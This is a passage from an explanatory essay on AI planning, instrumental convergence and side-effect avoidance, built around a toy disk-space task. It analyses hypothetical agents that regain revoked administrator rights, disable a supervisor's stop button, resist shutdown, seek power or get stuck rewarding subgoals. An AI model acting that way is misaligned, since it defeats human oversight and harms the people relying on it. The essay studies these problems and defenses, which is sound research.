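The critic found this clearer but still doubted it would work. A planner can protect its final goal by checking each action against it, but that requires a final goal. The critic thought fixed constraints tend to be either easy to get around or so strict that the agent can't act. A corrigible agent can ask the person in charge when it is unsure, but the proposed agent may not have one. Another commenter pointed out that good plans sometimes obstruct subgoals on purpose, as when a restaurant closes for renovation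 and its chefs can't cook.

Causal links in partial-order planning are a literal, working version of these constraints. For the goal {space, thesis}, the plan that purges the cache contains four:

- From the start to purge-cache, protecting the cache until the agent purges it.
- From get-admin to purge-cache, protecting admin.
- From purge-cache to the end, protecting the free space.
- From the start to the end, protecting the thesis.

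These links support both the observation about cakes and cocoa and the critic's point. When the goal is {space}, no link protects the thesis, so its owner is in the same position as the taxi driver.

The link for admin is more troubling because the planner treats any step that removes administrator rights before the purge as a threat. In a classical planner this is harmless, since the only steps are the agent's own. But an agent that monitored its links while acting, and repaired any that broke, would try to regain its rights if a user revoked them. Ward and colleagues' coffee robot resists being switched off for the same reason. The constraint that keeps the eggs safe can also protect the agent's access and power from the people supervising it, which is the opposite of corrigibility.

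Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* describes the same kind of constraint in an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Each of its subgoals must avoid interfering with the goals above it, so it gathers matter in a way that leaves the matter usable for paperclips. This constraint protects only paperclip production. The restaurant's constraints also protect people's interests because of what the restaurant is for and who depends on it, so once the final goal is gone, the proposal would need something else to make the constraints that broad.

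### When the means becomes the end

A planner should drop a subgoal when it stops being useful. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes that people usually don't drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone. A planner that starts afresh for each task behaves the same way. For example, it doesn't plan for the agent to become an administrator if the agent already has free space.

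This can fail when a system stores a subgoal without its purpose. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in small grid worlds. The agent reliably fetched the key when a locked door blocked the way. After the researchers removed the door, the key was useless but still influenced the agent's behaviour. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in its instructions didn't fully override this association.

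Rewarding a subgoal can have a worse effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses this with a three-state model. In the common state, the agent receives a reward of 0 per step, and each attempt to move to the instrumental state succeeds with only a small probability ε. In the instrumental state, it receives −1 per step and can either stay or move to the terminal state, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. The best policy is always to move on, and the worst is to reach the instrumental state and stay there, which gives an average reward of −1 per step.

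With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a full cycle lasts 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step. A designer who sees that the middle state leads to the reward might add a bonus for each step the agent spends there. If the bonus is above 1.25, one-sixteenth of the real reward, the agent scores higher by staying in the middle state forever, which is the worst policy under the original reward.

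Marklund and colleagues describe such errors as a mixture of reward, which a state pays immediately, and value, which includes the future rewards it leads to:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV,

where r is the true reward, V is the value and β is the degree of confusion between them. With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.13. Their first theorem shows that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, produces the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough.

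The confusion can arise from a standard way of learning rewards, in which people choose between short samples of behaviour. People tend to consider what each sample is likely to lead to, but the learning method assumes they judge only the rewards within it. If every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the method learns the value function instead of the reward. In the three-state model, this again produces the worst policy unless M is very small.

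The theorems about the worst policy cover only this model. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't often revisit the states that people want, but can easily remain in unrewarding states that lead to them. In one real case, an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Its learned reward function rewarded it for being near the top of the ladder, so it stayed there. In an older experiment, designers rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it circled the goal without reaching it.

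The same mechanism gives an AI an unusual reason to avoid being switched off. If people want it to shut down and it has learned to value steps toward shutdown, it could stay on to keep taking those steps. In the usual argument, as with the coffee robot, staying on helps the AI achieve some other goal.

A value network in MCTS doesn't cause this problem by itself. It may correctly give a high value to the state after get-admin, but the search uses that estimate once, in place of the rest of a playout. The problem arises when the estimate becomes a reward that the agent collects at every step. According to Arbital, adding up instrumental values can count the same benefit more than once, and an agent waiting in the middle state keeps collecting reward from that error indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues point to a method from 1999 for adding rewards without changing which policies are best.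 It rewards the agent for moving to a more promising state and penalizes it for moving back, so going round in circles adds no extra reward.

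## Whether power-seeking depends on the planner

In the disk-space task, whether the agent needs administrator rights depends mostly on the goal and the available actions. Some AI safety researchers think the same is true of power in general. Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would by default have reasons to gather resources, according to *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016). Bostrom's thesis that many goals share the same useful means is about goals and situations, and it doesn't specify a planning algorithm either.

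The case that architecture is irrelevant has four steps:

1. Resources and open options help with most goals, because of how the world is arranged.
2. If people can redirect a decision procedure from one goal to another, it will choose resources and open options for most of those goals.
3. People can redirect useful AI systems, because they want them to do many different tasks.
4. Most useful AI systems will therefore tend to seek power, whatever planner they use.

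### Resources in a universe of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalized the claim about resources. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each time step, the agent chooses an action in every region, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final states of the regions, and it follows a strategy that maximizes utility.

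Suppose nothing that happens in one region affects the agent's utility. The region may still offer a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that produces new resources without permanently using any up. Building solar panels is an example, since they eventually replace the energy used to build them. If the new resources would let the agent do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. This remains true if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the largest effect the region's state could have on the agent's utility.

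In their toy example, each region is a string of *m* bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. If the agent doesn't care about a region and the other regions start with at least *m* zeros, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in that region, or all but one. If the agent does care about the region, it still interferes, burning bits or setting them to 1 until at most one zero is left.

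The same reasoning explains why optimal plans in the disk-space task acquire administrator rights for {space, thesis} but not for {space}, where the rights add nothing.

These proofs all hold however the agent finds its strategy, provided it finds the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that exact maximisation is impossible in any realistic environment, and that their model may be of little use for predicting what a particular limited algorithm will do.

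### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked for how many goals seeking power is the best choice. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

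Here R(*s*) is the reward in *s*, V\* is the total discounted reward of the best policy starting from *s*, and E is the average over a range of reward functions. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward the agent gets just for being in *s*. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

In one example, an agent can shut down, enter a left room or enter a right room. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave. In the right room, the agent can stay in either of two states. In the left room, it can stay in only one, and can visit the other at most every second step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state in the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. The matching state in the left room falls in between, at about 0.59 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

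The main result doesn't depend on that particular distribution. If we take any reward function and swap its rewards between states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the right room over the left as favour the left over the right. This is because the right room contains a copy of everything the agent can do in the left one. For the same reason, at least as many favour either room over shutdown as the reverse.

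These results concern optimal policies, so they apply equally to every planner that finds one.

### Retargetability

Many planners don't find optimal plans. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced the assumption of optimal planning with a property they call retargetability.

Let θ be a setting of the decision procedure, such as a utility function, and let *f*(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome from the set A under that setting. The orbit of θ is the set of settings that result from permuting it, for instance by swapping the utilities of two outcomes. The procedure is *n*-fold retargetable from A to B if every orbit has *n* permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions, for every setting θ in the orbit that makes A more likely than B:

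1. Each φᵢ turns θ into a setting that makes B more likely than A.
2. Each resulting setting is one that the procedure allows.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same setting, even when they start from different ones.

The theorem is that in every orbit, at least *n* times as many settings favour B over A as favour A over B. The proof is by counting. The permutations map each setting that favours A to *n* settings that favour B. These are all distinct, because a single permutation never maps two different settings to the same one, and the third condition rules out overlaps between permutations.

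In the paper's simplest example, the setting is a whole number from 1 to 6. The procedure picks outcome A if the number is 1 and outcome B otherwise. Each of the five permutations that swap 1 with another number redirects the procedure from A to B, so it picks B for five of the six settings.

A second example uses the video game Pac-Man. The character can die at once, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. For each decision rule, the table shows how many of the six assignments make survival more likely than death.

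| Rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely | Average chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Pick the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Pick at random, strongly favouring higher utility (Boltzmann) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Pick any outcome worth at least 3 (satisficing) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Pick at random, ignoring utility | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
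| Always pick death (the "stubborn" rule) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

The stubborn rule isn't retargetable, because changing the utilities never affects its choice. Turner and Tadepalli also prove the tendency for a rule that takes the best of *k* randomly drawn options, a rule that picks at random from the top fraction of all options, and any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. In each case, B must contain *n* copies of A, and the swaps that produce them must leave the full set of options unchanged.

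In the last column, the average chance of death is one in three under every rule except the stubborn one, because death is one of three outcomes. The tendency to survive arises because two outcomes involve survival and only one involves death, so the result holds even for a rule that picks the worst outcome.

Turner and Tadepalli then consider *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game in which an agent got stuck at the top of a ladder. The agent has five possible first moves, including climbing down. If its rewards depend only on the first move, most reward functions favour one of the other four moves, even if climbing down is the only way to stay alive. If its rewards depend on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps, most favour staying alive and leaving the first room, because far more screens are possible outside it. So the tendency to seek power depends on whether the goal concerns immediate actions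 or later outcomes.

Whether changing the reward can redirect an algorithm also depends on the algorithm's ability. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for video games, never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of reward can send it to the rooms beyond. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms, where it could find a sword. If the reward depends on the items it holds at the end, it stays in the first room only if the key there is worth more than the sword, and swapping the two values makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect sufficiently powerful planning algorithms to be retargetable in the same way. They speculate that more impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can redirect them.

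### Applying the test to four planners

Turner and Tadepalli don't apply their test to individual planner architectures. The answers below are inferences from how the algorithms work.

A sound and complete planner is retargetable by design, whichever direction it searches in. Suppose goals in the disk-space task can also list facts that must be false, so a user can name one exact final state. Eight of the ten reachable states include administrator rights. The planner must return a working plan for any of the ten states the user names, so it acquires the rights for eight goals and not for the other two. Four permutations satisfy the definition with *n* = 4, each swapping the two goals that don't include the rights with a different pair from the eight that do.

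Limiting the length of the plan weakens the tendency, much as DQN's poor exploration does:

| Maximum number of steps | States within reach | States with administrator rights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 (33%) |
| 2 | 6 | 4 (67%) |
| 3 | 9 | 7 (78%) |
| 4 | 10 | 8 (80%) |

An HTN planner can be retargeted only among the plans its method library allows. If the only method for the task free-space is to get administrator rights and purge the cache, the planner returns that plan whatever final state the user would prefer. Like the rule that always picks death, it can't be retargeted, but it acquires the rights every time because the method includes that step. If the method instead requires the agent to have the rights already, the agent never acquires any. Whether a planner that can't be retargeted tends to seek power therefore depends on how it was designed. An HTN planner is as retargetable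 as forward search if its recursive methods allow every sequence of actions or if it can insert actions freely.

MCTS is retargetable as far as its evaluator and search budget allow. In an AlphaZero-style search, a very low prior for get-admin can keep a search with an ordinary budget from trying that action. The planner then deletes the thesis, even if a plan that starts with get-admin would score higher. A larger budget makes the search easier to redirect. If a trained network scores the states, changing the goal may also require retraining it.

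The result depends on how users express their goals. Ordinary STRIPS goals list only facts that must be true, and only three of the seven counted earlier require administrator rights. The share of goals that lead to administrator rights therefore falls from 80 to 43 percent, even though the planner and the task are the same. The theorem no longer applies, because no swapping of the thesis, cache and log turns {space} into a goal that needs administrator rights.

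### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He replaces the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' example with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, so by the same theorem at least as many reward functions favour Dreamland as favour either room.

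One could accept this, but then engineers could remove the danger by giving agents a Dreamland. One could instead reply that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as roughly equivalent to being switched off. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it gives up the state-counting method that made shutdown look unattractive.

His deeper objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on permutations of them. Mathematically, the utilities a person assigns to helping an old lady across the street and to robbing her could be swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of permutations in which a crime has the highest utility. But because the person's values come from upbringing and character rather than from shuffling, the longer list barely changes the chance that they will commit a crime.

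Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward functions would train different internal goals into an agent, which would make real systems retargetable through training. They don't claim to have proved that people will build power-seeking AI, and they note that reward shapes a network but doesn't guarantee that it will pursue reward in new situations. So the theorem doesn't give the probability that a trained system ends up with a power-seeking goal. The missing information is easier to get for a hand-built planner, because an engineer can collect the goals that users actually enter and count how many of the resulting plans acquire new access.

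Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants the assumption that an agent's desires are random and finds that much less follows than Bostrom suggests. When the agent has only two options, it is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more, Gallow finds a slight bias toward options that leave less to chance. For example, an agent might choose three options with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 percent. In choices that unfold over time, he also finds a bias toward actions that allow more choices later, and, in many cases, toward keeping one's current desires. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.)

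Gallow compares two ways of planning. A "resolute" agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent first works out what it would choose later, then reasons backward to the present. Suppose each agent is offered ten different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. Nine of the ten plans begin by waiting, so the resolute agent has a 90 percent chance of waiting on the first day. The sophisticated agent compares the first prize with the best of the other nine, and also has a 90 percent chance of waiting. In this game, both methods have the same bias toward waiting, but for different reasons.

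The size of the bias can differ between the two agents, however. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing roulette leads to more possible choices, so both agents are biased toward it, but the sophisticated agent is more likely to take the safe option. A bias toward more choices can therefore make an agent less likely to survive, and the planning method affects by how much.

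Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He compares four definitions of when one situation gives an agent more power than another. In his model, the agent maximises expected utility and has a random utility function.

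| X gives more power than Y if … | The agent is … |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | more likely to choose X than Y |
| X extends Y's range of lotteries in every direction | almost certain to choose X |
| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's range, and more | at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| X extends a relabelled copy of Y's range in every direction | more likely to choose X than Y |

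In the disk-space task, the agent can reach eight final states if it starts with get-admin and five if it starts with delete-thesis. Four states are reachable from both, and the fifth state reachable from delete-thesis is the one where the agent ends without administrator rights. If that state is swapped for one that only get-admin can reach, all five are among get-admin's eight, so an agent with random preferences is at least as likely to start with get-admin. If every ranking of the final states is equally likely, get-admin is the better start in four cases out of nine, delete-thesis is better in one, and they tie in the other four. Letting the agent give up its rights at the end would make the finished plan safer, but it would also remove the one case where delete-thesis is better.

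Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents prefer. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. If the agent wants only to avoid one outcome, it succeeds with certainty under the first option and with probability 5/6 under the second. If it wants only one particular outcome, it succeeds with probability 1/3 under the first and 1/2 under the second, so which option gives more power depends on what the agent wants.

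Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete control over what happens, since that would help with nearly any goal. It is less useful in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from such control and pursuing power requires significant sacrifices.

These drawbacks matter for Thorstad's distinction between seeking some power and seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently. An agent might resist being switched off without seeking to control anyone, or keep its options open without taking every available resource. Sharadin (2024) considers two accounts of what it means to promote a goal and argues that convergence arguments don't support their most alarming conclusions under either. The theorems make it plausible that many kinds of planner would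 seek some power, but they don't establish that any of them would seek enough to disempower humanity permanently.

### Algorithms that change the incentive

Thorstad suggests that some arguments about power-seeking may depend heavily on assumptions about a system's architecture. In several cases, the choice of algorithm changes the incentive to seek power.

The clearest involve being interrupted. Suppose a robot earns 1 for crossing a room, but a supervisor stops it half the time, and then it earns nothing. It can also disable the stop button first, which costs 0.2 and guarantees that it gets across, for a total of 0.8. Two standard learning algorithms draw different conclusions:

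- Sarsa values a move by the action the robot actually takes next, including the stops that the supervisor imposes. It learns that crossing with the button intact is worth 0.5, so it disables the button.
- Q-learning values a move as if the robot will always take the best action next. It learns that crossing with the button intact is worth 1, so it leaves the button alone.

Sarsa is called on-policy because it learns the value of the behaviour that actually occurs, while Q-learning is called off-policy. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa so too. Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt extended the analysis to more algorithms in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) and found that some ignore changes to their actions, while others try to avoid them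 to varying degrees.

The difference depends on how the system records an interruption. If Q-learning records a stop as a failed attempt to continue, rather than as a different action, it also learns that crossing is worth 0.5. Similarly, MCTS with a simulator that includes the supervisor would average the interruptions into its score and disable the button. A classical planner would leave the button alone because its model contains no other actors, but it would plan around the supervisor if an engineer added one to the model.

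Another approach is to optimise less. Satisficing, or accepting any plan that meets a set threshold, isn't reliably safe because, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares note, building a powerful agent to do the job is a sure way to meet the threshold. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) starts from a base distribution over plans, such as the plans people normally carry out. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

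A quantilizer limits how much more likely any plan can become. Suppose system administrators who need disk space delete someone's thesis once in 1,000 cases. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 is at most 10 times as likely as the administrators to choose any plan, so it deletes the thesis at most once in 100 cases, however highly its evaluator scores deletion. An optimal planner with the goal {space} deletes it every time.

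A quantilizer's protection against power-seeking comes from its base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli prove that quantilizers tend to seek power when every option is equally likely in the base distribution, but their result doesn't cover a quantilizer based on human behaviour. If people rarely seize power, a quantilizer that imitates them will rarely do so either. However, it will also rarely find plans that are much better than human ones, and lowering *q* to find more of them weakens the protection.

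A third approach shortens the agent's horizon. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers proposed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a method for training agents by reinforcement learning. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of whether it is a good idea, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also rewards a step for the results it makes possible later. Under MONA, the agent has no incentive to set up a later trick that the overseer wouldn't approve of. In tests with language models on two-step tasks, and in a grid world where an agent could tamper with a sensor, MONA prevented multi-step cheating that ordinary training produced.

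On the disk-space task, a short horizon without approval reduces power-seeking but leads the agent to delete the thesis. Suppose freeing space earns 1 point. With ordinary training and no discounting, get-admin is worth 1 because purge-cache can follow it. If only the immediate result counts, get-admin is worth 0 and delete-thesis is worth 1. If an overseer then subtracts 2 points for deleting the thesis and adds 0.5 for getting administrator rights, delete-thesis is worth −1 and get-admin is worth 0.5, so the agent takes the safe first step. It gets the rights because the overseer foresaw a use for them, so safety depends on the overseer's foresight.

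## Side effects and where to check for them

An overseer who penalises an agent for deleting a thesis has to know in advance that the thesis matters. Planning researchers have looked for protection that needs less foresight. They treat any change that isn't part of the goal as suspect, and have the planner prefer plans that make few such changes, or few that interfere with anyone. This requires deciding how to count the changes and where to check for them. The planner can test each action before adding it to a plan, or the task itself can include a penalty for side effects, so that an ordinary planner avoids them by looking for a plan with a low total penalty.

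### Three ways to count

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define three kinds of side effect. Two of them concern agents who use the same environment after the plan has run:

- A fluent side effect is a changed fact that isn't part of the goal. ("Fluent" is a technical term for a fact that can change.) Either the fact is true at the end but was neither true at the start nor in the goal, or it was true at the start and is false at the end.
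- A goal side effect is a goal that some agent could have reached before the plan ran and can't reach afterwards.
- A policy side effect is a goal that some agent could have reached by following a particular policy and can no longer reach that way. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state.

To count goal side effects, someone has to list the goals that other agents might have and give each a weight. A plan's score is the total weight of the goals it makes unreachable.

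Suppose the author needs the thesis, an auditor needs the log, and nobody can restore either once it is gone. With both weights set to 1, the three irredundant plans for {space} score as follows:

| Plan | Changes outside the goal | Fluent side effects | Goal side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete-thesis | thesis lost | 1 | 1 |
| get-admin, purge-cache | admin gained, cache lost | 2 | 0 |
| get-admin, stop-log | admin gained, log lost | 2 | 1 |

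Counting facts favours deleting the thesis because a thesis and a cache count equally. An engineer can fix this by weighting the facts, and here any weight above 2 for the thesis is enough, but someone again has to know that the thesis matters.

Counting blocked goals favours the cache plan, as most people would, but the result depends just as much on which goals are listed. If the list contains only the auditor's goal, deleting the thesis scores 0 too. The count also leaves out the administrator rights that the agent keeps, because having them doesn't stop the author or the auditor from doing anything. A planner that minimises goal side effects therefore has no reason to avoid gaining power unless that power blocks a listed goal.

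The weights matter most when every plan hurts someone. If the cache were already empty, the agent would have to choose between the thesis and the log, and equal weights would produce a tie. Klassen and colleagues suggest that a weight could be the probability that a particular agent acts next with a particular goal. The best plan then gives the next agent the highest chance of still being able to achieve its goal.

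Policy side effects also cover milder harm, where a plan disrupts someone's policy for reaching a goal but they can still reach it another way. Suppose the author has a copy of the thesis on tape and can restore it. Deleting the file then has no goal side effect, because the author can still recover the thesis. But if the author was going to print the file from the disk, that plan now fails and the author has to make another. Every goal side effect is also a policy side effect for any policy that would have achieved the goal.

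### Checks inside the planner

The idea of building such protection into a planner predates these definitions. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of its opening examples, which is almost the disk-space task, a software agent has to bring disk use below 90 percent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that it hasn't backed up.

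They propose two kinds of constraint, where C is a logical sentence such as "this file exists":

- dont-disturb(C) means that no step of the plan may make C false if C was true at the start.
- restore(C) means that C may become false along the way but must be true again at the end, unless the goal requires it to be false.

A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the user's goal, so the agent should refuse a request it can't carry out safely. The goal takes priority over restore constraints, because Weld and Etzioni regard tidiness as less important than a direct order.

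Both constraints forbid only new damage. If a user wants certain files kept private and one of them is already public, the agent doesn't have to fix that. As a result, a set of dont-disturb constraints is always consistent, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them, but the constraints can still make the goal impossible.

To enforce dont-disturb, Weld and Etzioni adapted the way partial-order planners look for threats to causal links. Before adding an action, the planner compares each of its effects with each constraint and works out when the effect would violate it. For example, if the constraint is "P or Q", an action that makes P false violates it only when Q is false too. If a violation is possible, the planner has four options:

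- Disavow: if the effect was already true at the start, it changes nothing, so the planner adds the action.
- Confront: if the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner adds the action and also a subgoal that the condition be false when the action runs.
- Evade: the planner adds the action and also a subgoal that keeps the constraint true in another way, such as making Q true.
- Refuse: the planner leaves the action out and looks for another one.

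In their file example, the constraint requires every file to either still exist or be on tape. To free space, the planner considers deleting paper.tex, which violates the constraint unless the file is on tape. The planner can't disavow the effect, because the file exists at the start, and can't confront it, because deletion always removes the file. It must either evade the problem by archiving the file to tape or refuse to delete it.

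The test takes little computation. Its running time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the size of the constraints. The test's influence on the rest of the search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer options to explore, which can speed up planning, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or may never stop.

Confronting and evading also affect safety by giving the agent new subgoals. To archive the paper, the agent needs access to the tape drive. If that takes administrator rights, an agent that could have deleted the file without them now has a reason to acquire them. On the disk-space task, where there is no tape, dont-disturb(thesis) means the agent must get administrator rights, just as adding the thesis to the goal does. Adding a second constraint against gaining those rights leaves no plan, so the agent turns down the request.

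With a restore constraint, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal without considering tidiness, then adds steps to clean up. Suppose an engineer gives the agent an extra action, drop-admin, which gives up administrator rights. If a restore constraint requires the agent to give up any such rights it gains, a planner that has chosen to purge the cache will add drop-admin at the end.

This procedure can fail when damage is permanent. Suppose the user has put only a restore constraint on the thesis, and the planner picks delete-thesis in the first phase. In the second phase it finds no way to bring the thesis back, so it abandons that cleanup goal, even though purging the cache would have avoided the loss. The planner could return to the first phase whenever cleanup fails, but it might then have to search every way of reaching the goal. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge this flaw but report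 that it did not arise in the cases they investigated, because most actions on computers and in kitchens are reversible. Restore is therefore a reasonable constraint for compressed files and open drawers, but a poor one for anything irreplaceable.

Other planners would need different versions of the dont-disturb test. Forward search can discard any state in which a protected fact has become false, because each of its nodes is a complete state. R-HTN's directives apply a similar test one step ahead. A strict HTN planner can reject an action, but it can work around a violation only if its library contains a suitable recipe. MCTS can test the states it samples, but would miss violations in the states it doesn't sample.

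### Checks inside the task

Weld and Etzioni observe that safe planning can be written as a standard planning problem. Klassen and colleagues do this for all three kinds of side effect. They compile the task, translating it into a new task whose optimal plans are those with the lowest side-effect score. Any planner that finds optimal plans and supports the new task's features can then solve it.

To minimise changed facts, the translation sets the cost of the original actions to 0 and adds some bookkeeping:

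1. An action called "end" becomes applicable once the goal holds. After it runs, the original actions are no longer available.
2. Each fact outside the goal gets two new actions. One is free and applicable only if the fact has its original value. The other costs 1 and is applicable only if the fact has changed.
3. The new goal requires the planner to account for every one of these facts.

On the disk-space task, a planner can run delete-thesis and then "end", incur a penalty of 1 for the lost thesis, and confirm at no further penalty that the cache, the log and the absence of administrator rights are unchanged. Purging the cache or stopping the log incurs a penalty of 2, so the plan with the lowest penalty still deletes the thesis.

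The translation for goal side effects is more complicated, because the planner has to work out what other agents could do afterwards. Once the original goal holds, a special action saves a copy of the state. For each listed goal, the planner then starts from the saved state and tries to reach the goal using the actions of the agent who has it. It can also give up on a goal and take a penalty equal to the goal's weight. After the agent purges the cache, the author still has the thesis and the auditor still has the log, so there is no penalty.

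For policy side effects, the translation uses regression, the rule behind backward chaining. It computes what must be true before the last step of another agent's existing plan, before the last two steps, and so on. If the state the first agent leaves behind meets any of these conditions, the other agent can still use that part of the plan.

Klassen and colleagues tested the translations on a wildlife domain of their own and on adapted versions of three standard domains. In the wildlife domain, a robot truck drives across a grid to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. Driving straight to the factory blocks all three goals, but the truck can clean up to three squares, which is enough to make two of the goals reachable again.

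The table shows results for four of the twelve problems:

| Problem | Goal side effects, ordinary plan | Goal side effects, fewest changed facts | Goal side effects, fewest blocked goals | Planning time, ordinary plan | Planning time, fewest blocked goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 s | 38.0 s |
| Floortile-a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 s | 56.4 s |
| Floortile-c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 s | 97.2 s |
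| Storage-c | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 s | 16.2 s |

In the wildlife domain, minimising changed facts reduced them from 17 to 13 but didn't help the animals. In floortile-a, where robots paint patterns on a floor, it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left reachable. This may be because, under the domain's rules in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, no robot can stand on a painted tile, so a plan that changes few facts can still cut another robot off from part of the floor. In floortile-c and storage-c, however, minimising changed facts removed every goal side effect.

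In the wildlife domain, minimising policy side effects was a faster way to help the animals. It took 6.5 seconds and left one policy side effect. Every blocked goal also counts as a disrupted policy, so this plan blocked at most one goal, which is as good as the plan that took 38 seconds to find.

These results show that the method works, but not how often it is needed. In seven of the twelve problems, the ordinary plan blocked none of the listed goals. Three of the other five are the same storage problem with different numbers of irrelevant objects. With three times as many objects, translating that problem took about 50 seconds instead of 0.9.

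The planning times aren't a comparison of planners either. Klassen and colleagues used LM-Cut for everything except minimising blocked goals, which requires actions whose effects depend on the current state. LM-Cut doesn't support such actions, so they used LAMA for those tasks and let it run to completion.

A translated task, like a higher cost for delete-thesis, protects people only if the planner looks for a low-cost plan. A planner that accepts the first plan it finds could return one that incurs the penalty. By contrast, Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints hold for every plan the planner returns, whatever its cost, but the engineer has to build the test into each planner.

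### Weighing changes against cost

Because Klassen and colleagues set the cost of the original actions to 0, their translation would accept a very long plan to avoid one small change. Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, minimise the cost of the actions and the number of changes together. They define the disruption of a plan π as the number of facts that differ between the initial state and the final state:

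D(π) = |I △ Γ(I, π)|

Here Γ(I, π) is the final state, and △ gives the facts that are in exactly one of the two states. Disruption includes the facts that the goal requires the plan to change, but the count of fluent side effects does not. Every plan for a task must make those changes, so they add the same amount to each plan's score. The plan that deletes the thesis has a disruption of 2, and the other two irredundant plans each have 3.

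In one example, a truck at location C has to deliver two packages. Two routes are equally short, but the first leaves the truck at A and the second brings it back to C, where it may be more useful for the next job. The first route has a disruption score of 6, and the second has a score of 4.

Pozanco and colleagues offer two translations, with a weight ω for each change. The "lazy" one works much like Klassen and colleagues' translation for changed facts. It waits until the goal holds, checks every fact, and adds ω for each fact that has changed. The "eager" one adds no new actions and only raises the costs of the existing ones:

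c′(*a*) = c(*a*) + ω · |(add(*a*) \ I) ∪ (del(*a*) ∩ I)|

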